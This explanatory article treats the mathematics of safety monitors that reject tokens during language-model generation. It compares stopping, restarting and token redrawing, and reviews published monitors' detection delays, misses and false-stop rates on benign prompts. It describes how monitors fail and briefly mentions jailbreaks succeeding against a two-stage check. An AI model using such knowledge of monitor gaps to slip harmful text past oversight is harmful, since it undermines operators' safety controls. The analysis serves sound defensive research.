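# What distribution a language model produces when a safety filter rejects tokens during generation

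## Language models, monitors and the conditioned model

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. Chatbots and coding assistants write by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it and repeating. Companies that deploy these models often also run a safety monitor, a second program that reads the text as it is generated and can reject a token that would make it unacceptable, for example by completing a step in making a weapon or somebody's home address. After a rejection, the model can draw another token for the same position. This procedure, called token redrawing, changes how likely the model is to produce a given text.

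### Tokens, prefixes and the base model

Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. A prefix is the answer so far, with the user's prompt taken as given. For each prefix, the model produces a list of next-token probabilities that sum to one. The list includes an entry for a special end symbol that stops the answer.

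Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ,

P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) × p(end | x₁…xₙ),

where the vertical bar means "given". If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 when their turns come, and the end symbol then has 0.8, the answer as a whole has probability 0.144. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, start from the other end. They define a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings and recover the next-token probabilities from it; the probability of a prefix is then the total probability of all complete strings that begin with it. Both views are needed, because sampling only ever uses next-token probabilities, while what anyone cares about is the finished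 answer. The distribution P over complete outputs is the base model.

The two views agree only if generation ends with probability one. Suppose the end symbol has probability 1/4 at the first position, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. Every list of next-token probabilities still sums to one, but the probability of never stopping is 1/2, so the probabilities of all finite texts sum to only 1/2. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) analyzes this failure in general. A length limit prevents it, and users typically set one anyway. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024), Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues include the limit in the definition by giving the end symbol probability one once a text has T tokens.

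Other settings belong to P as well. Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities. A value below one concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, and a value above one spreads it out. Top-p, often set around 0.9, keeps the smallest group of likely tokens that together hold that share of the probability, drops the rest and rescales what remains. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of the two operations also matters. When temperature was applied first, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept by a top-p of 0.9 from 2 to about 90,000. When top-p is applied first, it keeps the same tokens at any temperature. The widely used inference programs HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies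 top-p first, so the same network with the same temperature and top-p settings can be a different base model depending on the program that runs it.

Truncation can also change which of two whole outputs is more likely. In a toy model from Gareev and colleagues, "ab" is more likely than "ba", but keeping only the top two tokens at each position makes "ba" more likely. P therefore stands for the system as it runs with the monitor switched off, including its settings, so that the side effects of truncation aren't attributed to the monitor.

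### The monitor, and two meanings of passing

A monitor is a function that takes a text, partial or finished, and returns yes or no. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows the monitor to be a list of banned tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator. A classifier usually produces a probability that the text is unsafe, and a threshold converts that probability to yes or no. A monitor can run at every token, only on the finished response or, as in *SentGuard* (2026), at the end of each sentence.

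The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a monitor in two of these forms. One classifies the finished response, and the other classifies each token as the model writes it. To reduce false alarms, the token-level form flags a response only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe. So "the monitor flagged this prefix" means that the whole system flagged it, after applying any thresholds and rules of this kind.

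A monitor that checks an unfinished answer can judge either whether the text so far is unsafe or whether its likely continuations are. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". The prefix contains nothing harmful yet, so the first kind of monitor may let it through, while the second would give it a high risk score. Labelling every prefix with the verdict on the finished answer would be worse than either approach, since it would mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever an unsafe answer happened to begin with them.

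A monitor can judge both prefixes and finished texts, so "the output passes" can mean either that the monitor accepts the finished text or that it never flags a prefix. If the check of the finished text counts as the last prefix check, the second event implies the first. The converse holds only if the monitor never accepts a finished text that begins with a flagged prefix.

Nazeri and colleagues define a safety specification so that every extension of a harmful text is also harmful. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, make the same assumption and call it mild, but say it requires care. It can fail when a banned word is the beginning of a harmless one, or when unfinished code that no parser would accept becomes valid a line later. Lipkin and colleagues instead require that the prefix check reject a token only if no valid continuation exists. Some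 constraints make such a check possible. For example, if no word may exceed five letters, a short program can detect that no continuation will fix "north" followed by "ern".

Safety is harder because the meaning of a sentence depends on what follows it. Suppose an answer opens with "Drinking a little bleach cures a cold", then explains that this claim comes from a post circulating online and that following it can kill. A monitor reading token by token has good reason to flag the first sentence, even though one reading the whole answer should accept it. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the real-world example of "how to overdose", which a token-level monitor may block at the last word although the text is about preventing overdoses. The paper also measures how often monitors cause harmless answers to be blocked on four sets of sensitive but benign prompts. The smallest token-level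 Qwen monitor averaged 28.37%, against 17.09% for the Qwen monitor of the same size that reads the prompt and the full response. Missing context probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the two monitors differ in design and a larger token-level version averaged 11.41%.

A passing output is a complete output that the monitor accepts and did not flag at any earlier check during generation. This strict definition is the right one for a system that acts on prefixes, because such a system never generates the later sentence that would have made the flagged one acceptable. The set of passing outputs also depends on how often the monitor runs, because checking at the end of each sentence gives fewer chances for a false alarm than checking at every token.

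### The overall pass rate and the conditioned model

The overall pass rate, G, is the probability that an output of the base model passes, or in other words the sum of P(x) over all passing outputs. The conditioned model, P*, is what remains of the base model after one deletes every other output and rescales:

P*(x) = P(x)/G if x passes, and 0 if it does not.

A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a user asks whether bleach cures a cold, and the base model has just four possible answers.

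| Answer | P | Finished text accepted? | Any prefix flagged? | P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says no, bleach is a poison | 0.50 | yes | no | 0.714 |
| Quotes the claim, then rebuts it | 0.20 | yes | yes | 0 |
| Says yes | 0.10 | no | yes | 0 |
| Sends the user to a pharmacist | 0.20 | yes | no | 0.286 |

Here G is 0.70. If the monitor checked only finished texts, G would be 0.90 and the rebuttal would have a probability of 0.222 in the conditioned model. Because the monitor also checks unfinished texts, the conditioned model can never produce the rebuttal, even though it is a good answer.

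The sampling settings affect G because they change P. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0. These counts are too small to measure the effect of temperature, but they are a reason to report the temperature with any pass rate. Nobody can compute G exactly for a real system, because there are too many possible outputs. Nazeri and colleagues describe the outputs as a tree that branches once per vocabulary entry at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, the tree has 10⁵⁰⁰ leaves. One can still estimate G by sampling, and Re and colleagues list the closely related probability of a harmful output among the quantities that AI safety work needs.

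### Measuring the distance between distributions

Two measures of distance recur in this subject. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution Q from P is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)),

the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the log of how much more probable the output is under Q than under P. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences |Q(x) − P(x)|, which equals the largest gap between the probabilities that Q and P give to any single event.

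Let P answer "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and let Q split evenly. The total variation is 0.4. With natural logarithms, KL(Q‖P) is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, while KL(P‖Q) is about 0.37. The order matters most when one distribution gives zero probability to an output the other can produce. P* gives zero probability to every output that fails, so KL(P‖P*) is infinite whenever G is below one. KL(P*‖P) is finite and equals −log G.

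### Why the conditioned model is the natural target

Many distributions always pass the monitor, including one that prints the same harmless sentence forever. One reason to prefer P* is that it preserves the relative probabilities of passing outputs, and with them what the model has learned about those outputs. G cancels from the ratio of any two of their probabilities, so in the table the flat "no" is two and a half times as likely as the referral to a pharmacist both before and after conditioning. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 100 times as much probability to the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to the sentence that they were first cultivated in Africa. If both sentences pass, the ratio is still 100 after conditioning.

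The second argument concerns distance, and Kim and colleagues prove it in a few lines. Let Q be any distribution that always passes. On passing outputs P(x) equals G × P*(x), and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P*) + log(1/G).

The last term is the same for every Q. The first term is never negative and is zero only when Q is P*. So P* is the unique always-passing distribution closest to the base model. Its distance from the base model is log(1/G), which is about 0.36 in the bleach example, 0.01 at a pass rate of 99%, and 4.6 at a pass rate of 1%.

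The total variation distance between P* and P is 1 − G. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves the corresponding lemma for truncation at a single position: restricting a distribution to a subset that holds a share r of its probability moves it by 1 − r. The same arithmetic holds for whole outputs. However, P* is not the only distribution over the surviving outputs at this distance from P. In the bleach example, adding all of the removed 0.30 to the pharmacist answer would give the two surviving answers 0.5 each, and the total variation from P would still be 0.30. The KL divergence would rise from 0.36 to 0.46 because the balance between the surviving answers has shifted. KL divergence is therefore more informative than total variation about how a filter redistributes probability.

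*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives a third argument, about a constraint on how text is split into tokens. If the true distribution, which the model imitates, always satisfies the constraint, conditioning reduces the model's divergence from it by exactly log(1/G), however good the model was. Applying this argument to safety requires an ideal distribution of answers that never triggers the monitor, and false alarms violate that requirement. For example, if the ideal distribution includes answers that quote a falsehood to rebut it, and the monitor flags them, then P* gives them zero probability and its divergence from the ideal is infinite.

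Fidelity to P does not guarantee good text either. Gareev and colleagues compared ordinary top-k and top-p sampling with versions that prune the same tokens but preserve the relative probabilities of the surviving texts. In most configurations, the versions that preserved these probabilities scored worse on similarity to human writing. The finding may not transfer, since the pruning was unrelated to safety and the largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, but it is a reason not to treat P* as ideal in every respect. P* is also only as safe as its monitor, because an unsafe output that the monitor accepts (a miss) stays in and has its probability multiplied by 1/G, like every other accepted output. P* precisely defines "the same model, minus what the monitor rejects", so one can measure any filtering procedure against it.

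### The question

The formula for P* applies to finished outputs, but a language model samples one token at a time. One way to apply the monitor during sampling is to redraw each token it rejects. At a single position, this is equivalent to conditioning, because it keeps the relative probabilities of the tokens the monitor accepts. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that rescaling the model's probabilities for the allowed next tokens gives the distribution over those tokens that is closest in KL divergence to the model's own. But Lipkin and colleagues caution that rescaling position by position can distort the distribution over whole strings. Does rejecting tokens one at a time sample from P*, and if not, what distribution does it sample from?

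## What can happen after a rejection: stopping, restarting or redrawing

After a rejection, a system can redraw the rejected token, discard the whole draft and start again, or stop and send a refusal. These actions lead to different output distributions, even with the same base model and monitor.

Suppose a user asks for a stranger's home address, and the base model opens its answer with "Sorry" or "Sure", each with probability 0.5. Every answer that begins with "Sorry" passes. After "Sure", the next token begins the street address with probability 0.9, and the monitor rejects it. The next token has probability 0.1 of beginning a harmless question about why the user wants the address, and that answer passes. The overall pass rate G is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

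| Action after a rejection | "Sorry" answer | "Sure" answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and refuse | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Restart until a draft passes | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Restart, at most three drafts | 0.826 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| Redraw the rejected token | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

If the system stops or restarts, a "Sorry" answer is ten times as likely as a "Sure" answer, as in P*. Redrawing makes the two equally likely because it keeps the word "Sure". Every draft that opens with "Sure" then ends in the harmless question, including the nine in ten that would otherwise have given the address.

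### Stopping with a refusal

If a system stops at the first flag and returns a refusal, each passing output x keeps its original probability P(x), which equals G × P*(x). The user therefore gets a sample from P* with probability G and a refusal with probability 1 − G. Among finished answers, the distribution is exactly P*.

### Restarting from the beginning

Restarting gets rid of the refusals and keeps the balance between the answers. It is textbook rejection sampling applied to whole outputs, and the proof is short. Suppose the drafts are independent samples from P. For the system to deliver x on the k-th draft, the k − 1 earlier drafts must fail and the k-th must be x, which has probability (1 − G)ᵏ⁻¹ × P(x). Adding this up over all k gives a geometric series:

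P(x) × [1 + (1 − G) + (1 − G)² + …] = P(x)/G = P*(x).

The average number of drafts is 1/G, or about 1.8 in the address example.

A real system has to cap the number of drafts at some N. If all N drafts fail, which happens with probability (1 − G)ᴺ, the system has to refuse. If a draft passes, the output is still an exact sample from P*, because the cap multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor. A cap of one draft is the stop-and-refuse policy. In the address example, the refusal rate falls from 45% with one draft to 9.1% with three and 0.03% with ten.

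The proof assumes that every draft is sampled from the same P. It fails if the system raises the temperature or adds a warning to the prompt after a rejection, since either change alters P. It also fails if the system generates several passing drafts and delivers the one with the lowest risk score. Abandoning a draft at its first flag doesn't change the final distribution, because a flagged draft can never pass. Restarting with no limit on attempts makes misses 1/G times as frequent as they are with stopping.

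### What restarting costs

If each of a draft's d tokens has the same chance p of triggering a rejection, whatever came before it, the draft passes with probability (1 − p)ᵈ. Restarting until a draft passes then takes 1/(1 − p)ᵈ drafts on average.

| Chance of rejection per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01 drafts | 1.11 | 2.72 |
| 0.1% | 1.11 | 2.72 | about 22,000 |
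| 1% | 2.73 | about 23,000 | about 4 × 10⁴³ |

Restarting requires a modest number of extra tokens while the per-token rejection rate p times the draft length d is around one or less, and beyond that the number grows exponentially. Abandoning each draft at its first rejected token helps somewhat. The system then needs d accepted tokens in a row, which takes [1/(1 − p)ᵈ − 1]/p generated tokens on average. For a 100-token draft at a 1% rejection rate, that is 173 tokens instead of 273. For 1,000 tokens at the same rate, it is still about 2.3 million.

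Real rejections are concentrated on some prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 answers from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts, roughly half of which were labelled "malicious". An AI judge labelled 3.66% of the answers harmful. If a monitor matched those labels exactly and every prompt had the same failure rate, restarting would take 1.04 drafts on average. But only 509 prompts led to a harmful answer from any of the seven models, and 18 led to one from all seven.

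Restarting takes more drafts on average when rejections cluster on a few prompts, because the average number of drafts is the average of 1/G over prompts, and a few prompts with a low G can dominate it. If 99 prompts in 100 always pass and the last passes 1% of the time, the average pass rate is 99.01%, yet restarting takes 1.99 drafts on average, and about half of all drafts are for the last prompt.

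A deployed product shows a sign of the same clustering. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal. If every request had the same small chance of being flagged, a second attempt would nearly always succeed. So restarting probably works worst for the requests that need it, and if the number of drafts is capped, those requests will often end in a refusal anyway.

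### What published systems do on a flag

Anthropic's streaming classifiers stop the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute, reads the protected model's internal activations and scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores. After a single flag, the system blocks all later content.

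Developers see this as a stream that ends with the stop reason "refusal", possibly after some text has already arrived. Anthropic tells them to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the conversation, because continuing without a reset leads to more refusals. It also offers a retry on a different Claude model, which has its own pass rate G₂ and conditioned distribution P₂*. If the application hides the failed attempt, the user gets a sample from P* with probability G, a sample from P₂* with probability (1 − G) × G₂, and a refusal otherwise. The answers then come from a mix of the two models, and the second mainly answers requests for which the first has a low pass rate.

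OpenAI also uses classifiers in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast topic classifier first checks whether the content concerns a high-harm area such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute runs only on such content.

Developers of open monitors often let the operator choose what happens after a rejection. The token-level monitor in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* labels the user's prompt, and then each token of the response, as safe, controversial or unsafe. The surrounding software determines whether to interrupt generation. An operator can count "controversial" as safe or unsafe, and this choice alone changes which outputs pass, and therefore both G and P*.

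*PGuard* (2026), a monitor from Alibaba AAIG, reads the protected model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. It returns risk scores along with the generated tokens, without changing the model's token probabilities or sampling. The application can then only report flagged content, which leaves the output distribution equal to P, or interrupt the answer, which gives the stop-and-refuse mixture. It can also steer generation, which could give almost any distribution, depending on the steering method.

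*FreoStream* adds a second check before blocking an answer. When its token-level monitor flags a token, a second model predicts how the text will continue, then reasons about the whole text to judge whether it is safe. Wang and colleagues run this check in parallel with generation, and the system blocks the answer only if the second model also judges the text unsafe.

None of these systems redraws a single rejected token. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding classifier signals directly into sampling as future work. The Qwen report describes the closest experiment, which connects its monitor to a framework that deletes recent text and tries again. Software routinely rules out individual tokens for a different purpose, to keep output in a fixed format such as JSON. Redrawing in response to a safety monitor is so far a research method and not a documented industry practice, although companies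 do not publish everything they run.

### Text that is already on the screen

Restarting can fully replace a failed draft only if nobody has seen it, but chatbots usually display text as the model writes it. Kavumba and colleagues note that when a monitor judges complete responses, the operator can either hold the answer back until the check finishes, which adds delay, or display it immediately, which may leave unsafe text on the screen in the meantime.

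A buffer is a compromise between the two. The system generates a fixed number of tokens ahead of what it displays and discards them if the monitor raises a flag. The Qwen experiment with deletion used a 40-token buffer. At 50 tokens a second, this would delay the start of the answer by 0.8 seconds, and the text would then appear at normal speed until a flag. If the flag comes D tokens after the harm begins and the buffer holds b tokens, the user sees roughly D − b harmful tokens, or none if b is at least D.

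A restart also fails to sample from P* if the system keeps text it has already displayed. Suppose the screen in the address example shows "Sure" when the monitor rejects the next token. If the system keeps that word and restarts only the rest, "Sure" answers make up half of all outputs, as with token redrawing. To sample from P*, the system would usually have to replace the displayed "Sure" with "Sorry". To restart exactly without changing text the reader has seen, it therefore has to hold back the entire answer.

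Stopping is easier to combine with streaming, because the finished answers follow P* whatever the buffer size. Its weakness is that users can see fragments of failing drafts. Without a buffer, the monitor cuts harmful text short, but the openings of failing drafts still reach users as often as the base model writes them.

### How quickly monitors detect harm

Part of the delay depends on how often the monitor checks. *PGuard* can compute a score at every token or once every p tokens. With p set to 10, a token waits at most nine steps for the next score, so a buffer of nine tokens would cover this part of the delay. Rules against false alarms add a little more delay. The Qwen monitor waits for two consecutive unsafe tokens, and Anthropic's probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that a single spike does not end an answer.

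The rest of the delay is the time the harm takes to become recognisable. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses. The monitor's first flag fell inside that sentence in almost 86% of the responses. The monitor detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 samples that also contained the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly than a finished answer.

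Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses to test StreamGuard, their monitor that predicts whether a text will become harmful. Its largest version raised a flag by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. The figures for the Qwen monitor of the same size were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. Both monitors missed a response more often than they flagged it late. A flag at the last word of the marked sentence still counts as on time, so without a buffer a user might read the whole sentence before the monitor flags it.

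Monitors that check less often can still catch most cases early. *SentGuard*, which checks at the end of each sentence, had a detection rate of 89.75% at the second check and 99.81% at the sixth on a benchmark that includes model reasoning. Mishra and colleagues gave five classifiers only the first 30% of each response, and the classifiers scored about 85–95% as high as they did on full responses. The score reflects both how well a classifier catches harmful answers and how often it flags safe ones.

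An early flag may still be badly timed. Of the unsafe responses that *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. This figure leaves out the responses it missed, and it does not show whether the harm had begun by then. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared flags with the onset of harm, using 300 responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe token. The Qwen monitor and another token-level monitor, SCM, tended to stop before that token. *NExT-Guard* attributes this to overreaction to keywords, but a monitor that correctly anticipates harm would also stop early. Separating the two explanations requires harmless text, because both predict early stops on responses that become unsafe.

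### How often monitors stop harmless answers

*PGuard* includes such a test. The table gives the percentage of benign responses that each monitor flagged. Alpaca contains ordinary instructions, and WildChat contains real chatbot conversations. XSTest and OR-Bench contain mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous. PGuard has several versions, and the table shows one that reads the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

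| Monitor | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 0.12 | 1.94 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| PGuard | 0.21 | 4.43 | 2.43 | 6.52 |
| SCM, 7B | 1.48 | 9.06 | 6.33 | 6.14 |
| NExT-Guard | 0.43 | 8.10 | 58.40 | 29.87 |

These results complicate the keyword explanation, because the Qwen monitor stops early on unsafe responses but rarely stops harmless ones here, even when they contain alarming words. Fang and colleagues' monitor closely matched the annotated onset of harm, but it flagged more than half of the benign XSTest responses. Alibaba's researchers chose its threshold themselves because no official setting was available, so a better threshold might reduce that share.

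False-stop rates from different papers are hard to compare. On benign XSTest responses, Kavumba and colleagues measured 4.6% for the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen monitor, six times the rate in the table, and about 4.5% for their own monitor. The two teams may have used different responses to the same prompts. *SentGuard* averaged 7.41% on safe streaming responses across five benchmarks chosen by its developers.

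Anthropic's figures are far lower. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's earlier system raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The 2026 version flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of shadow deployment, in which it ran on real traffic without blocking anything. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the share of queries stopped wrongly would have been even smaller. But this classifier has fewer opportunities to be wrong than the Qwen monitor, because it looks only for help with a few kinds of weapons, while the Qwen monitor also covers violence, sexual content, personal data, self-harm and more.

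When a monitor wrongly flags a good answer, whether the user notices depends on what the system does next. If it refuses, the user sees that a reasonable question got no answer and can complain. If it restarts, the user gets a different answer that passes the monitor and can't tell that the monitor discarded a good one. An operator whose system restarts therefore has to log the discarded drafts to find out how often the monitor is wrong.

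A second check can remove many false stops. With GPT-4o as the protected model, *FreoStream* blocked 7.20% of harmless answers on four sets of sensitive prompts, against 28.71% when Wang and colleagues switched the second check off. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards, succeeded slightly more often with the second check (12.51%) than without it (12.03%). Alibaba's researchers had a separate reasoning model review the Alpaca responses that PGuard flagged, which cut the share of blocked responses from 0.215% to 0.056%. In both designs the second model examines only what the first one flags, so it cannot catch harmful text that the first one misses.

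## The distribution that redrawing tokens produces

Redrawing a rejected token wastes much less computation than restarting the answer. Whether it samples from P* depends on how its effects on the token distribution at each position combine over the whole answer.

### At a single position

Suppose that after some prefix the base model can write one of four tokens, a, b, c and d, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and that the monitor rejects a and d. The total probability of the accepted tokens, called the accepted mass α, is 0.45. The argument that showed restarting is exact for whole drafts also applies to redrawing single tokens. Each accepted token gets probability p(token)/α, so b gets 0.3/0.45, or two thirds, and the average number of draws is 1/α.

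Some systems reduce the number of draws by excluding any token the monitor has already rejected. This doesn't change the final distribution, because only bad tokens are excluded. At every draw b is still twice as likely as c, so b is chosen two thirds of the time whichever draw succeeds. Masking instead checks the entire vocabulary before drawing, sets the probability of every bad token to zero and rescales the rest, which gives p(token)/α directly. The methods differ only in speed. When Lipkin and colleagues generated strings that had to match a pattern, drawing with exclusion took 0.13 seconds per string and masking took 6.91, with similar accuracy.

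Masking is the standard way to keep output in a fixed format such as JSON, which is called constrained decoding. Masking gives the same probabilities as redrawing, so research on constrained decoding also applies to a yes-or-no safety monitor that redraws tokens. Most of the published evidence comes from that field.

### Over a whole answer

Multiplying the new token probabilities along a passing answer x of n tokens gives its probability under redrawing:

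q(x) = P(x) / [α₁(x) × α₂(x) × … × αₙ₊₁(x)].

Here αₜ(x) is the accepted mass at position t, after the first t − 1 tokens of x, and the last factor is for the end symbol. ∏α(x) denotes the denominator. In the address example, the only factor below one is the 0.1 after "Sure", so the harmless question has probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

The formula assumes that every prefix the system can reach has at least one acceptable next token and that the text ends before the length limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second assumption can fail. A model writing JSON may keep opening braces until it reaches the limit with the braces still open. The filter accepts each brace because a longer text could still close it.

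No accepted mass exceeds one, so q(x) is never smaller than P(x). Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this inequality to defend masking against the claim that it makes models less accurate. If the prompt stays the same, masking cannot make a correct answer that fits the format less likely. In one of their tests, models had to join the last letters of several names. With the prompt and the reasoning held fixed, masking raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%. But the inequality only compares q with P. Conditioning also makes every passing answer more likely, and by the same factor, whereas redrawing may raise different answers by different factors. The inequality also applies to misses, so they become at least as likely as they were without the monitor.

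There is another way to see where the distortion comes from. If the base model writes an answer that triggers no rejection, redrawing leaves it alone, and this happens with probability G. Therefore

q = G × P* + (1 − G) × R,

where R is the distribution of answers in which the system redrew at least one token. All of the distortion is in R. The stop-and-refuse policy has the same first term, with a refusal in place of R.

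The total variation distance between q and P* is therefore at most 1 − G. On a prompt with a 99% pass rate, redrawing shifts the probability of any event by at most one percentage point relative to P*. This bound is reassuring for ordinary traffic but much weaker for the few prompts on which rejections cluster. Even a shift of one percentage point can matter for a rare output, because an answer with a probability of one in a million under P* could rise to about 1%.

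### When redrawing is exact

Dividing P*(x) = P(x)/G by the formula for q gives

P*(x)/q(x) = ∏α(x)/G.

Lipkin and colleagues also show that the average of ∏α(x) over the outputs of redrawing is G, because q(x) × ∏α(x) is P(x), and P(x) summed over passing outputs is G. So q equals P* exactly when ∏α(x) is the same for every passing output. Otherwise, outputs whose product is below G appear too often and those whose product is above G too rarely. (The product can therefore serve as a weight for correcting the samples.)

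Melcer and colleagues tested a toy model that writes three letters, each of them A, B or C with probability 1/3. In one case, only AAA and BAA pass, and the system rejects any opening that cannot lead to one of them. For both strings, the accepted mass is 2/3 at the first position and 1/3 at each of the next two. Redrawing therefore gives each string a probability of 1/2, exactly as P* does, even though only 2 of the model's 27 possible outputs pass.

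Differences in answer length can make redrawing inexact, even when the monitor rejects the same share of the probability at every position. If that share is 0.1%, whatever the prefix, redrawing is exact when all answers have the same length, because the product is the same for all of them. But a 1,000-token answer has 900 more factors of 0.999 than a 100-token one, so redrawing makes it about 2.5 times as likely, relative to the short answer, as it is under P*. Gareev and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with top-k and top-p sampling, which also drop tokens and rescale at each position. The usual versions produced longer texts than versions that preserved the relative probabilities of whole texts.

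### Two tokens are enough to break it

In the simplest failure, also from Melcer and colleagues, a model writes two letters, each A or B with probability 1/2, and the monitor forbids AA. The monitor accepts either letter at the first position. After an A, it rejects a second A, so the accepted mass there is 1/2.

| Text | P | ∏α | P* | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
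| BA | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

P* spreads the probability of AA over the other three texts. Redrawing moves all of it to AB, the only passing text with the same first letter. To sample from P*, the system would have to start with A only a third of the time, so it would have to account for how likely each first letter is to lead to a passing text.

If B follows A with probability 0.0001 instead of 1/2, P* gives AB a probability of about 0.0001. Redrawing still gives it 1/2, because half of all texts begin with A, and once the monitor has ruled out a second A, only B remains. With redrawing, AB is therefore about 5,000 times as likely as it is under P*.

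Several moderate rejections over a longer text can produce the same effect. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers strings of five bits in which a string that starts with 0 may only continue with zeros. If the base model chooses every bit at random, 17 strings pass and P* gives each 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because it divides the base probability of 1/32 by the accepted mass at each step, and the last four accepted masses of 1/2 multiply to 1/16. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same rule on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, with a prompt that asked for a binary string ending in 1. Without the rule, about 90% of the model's strings ended in 1. With masking, only 30% did, because a string that opened with 0 had to become 00000.

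Masking can also reverse which of two answers is more likely. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which the model's most likely recommendation is "soccer shoes", which the shop does not sell. The shop does sell "used soccer shoes", which have a probability of 0.324, and "soccer gloves", which have a probability of 0.06. Masking raises the gloves to 0.6 and the used shoes to just 0.36, because the model has usually generated "soccer" before the mask blocks "shoes".

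*AdapTrack* (Li, Li, Li and Jin, 2025) reports a similar case in code completion. A model had to choose a function for computing the rank of a matrix. Its most probable choice, matrix_rank, no longer existed at that location in the installed version of the library. The correct replacement, linalg.matrix_rank, had a probability of 19.21%, and the unrelated matrix_power had 0.20%. Masking raised matrix_power to 57.70% but the correct function only to 20.12%. After "matrix_", the model gave "rank" a probability of 99.59%, and masking "rank" moved that probability to the other functions beginning with "matrix_".

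### Measuring the distortion

The formula for q also gives its KL divergence from P*. Taking logarithms of q(x)/P*(x) = G/∏α(x) and averaging over outputs of redrawing yields

KL(q‖P*) = E_q[Σ log(1/αₜ)] − log(1/G),

where E_q stands for that average and the sum runs over positions. In the example with equally likely letters, half the texts pass through an accepted mass of 1/2, so the first term is 0.5 × log 2 = 0.347. The pass rate is 3/4, and log(4/3) = 0.288. The difference is 0.059 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With the probability of 0.0001, it is 3.91 nats.

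Melcer and colleagues' three-letter model can be used to check the identity against samples. They drew 10,000 texts for each set of forbidden strings and measured the KL divergence from P*. With no strings forbidden, sampling noise alone gave a divergence of 0.0014.

| Forbidden | Pass rate | KL from the identity | KL measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 26/27 | 0.0073 | 0.0075 |
| AAA and CCC | 25/27 | 0.0131 | 0.0155 |
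| AAA and AAC | 25/27 | 0.0451 | 0.0429 |
| All but AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 4/27 | 0.1733 | 0.1771 |
| All but AAA and BAA | 2/27 | 0 | 0.0000 |

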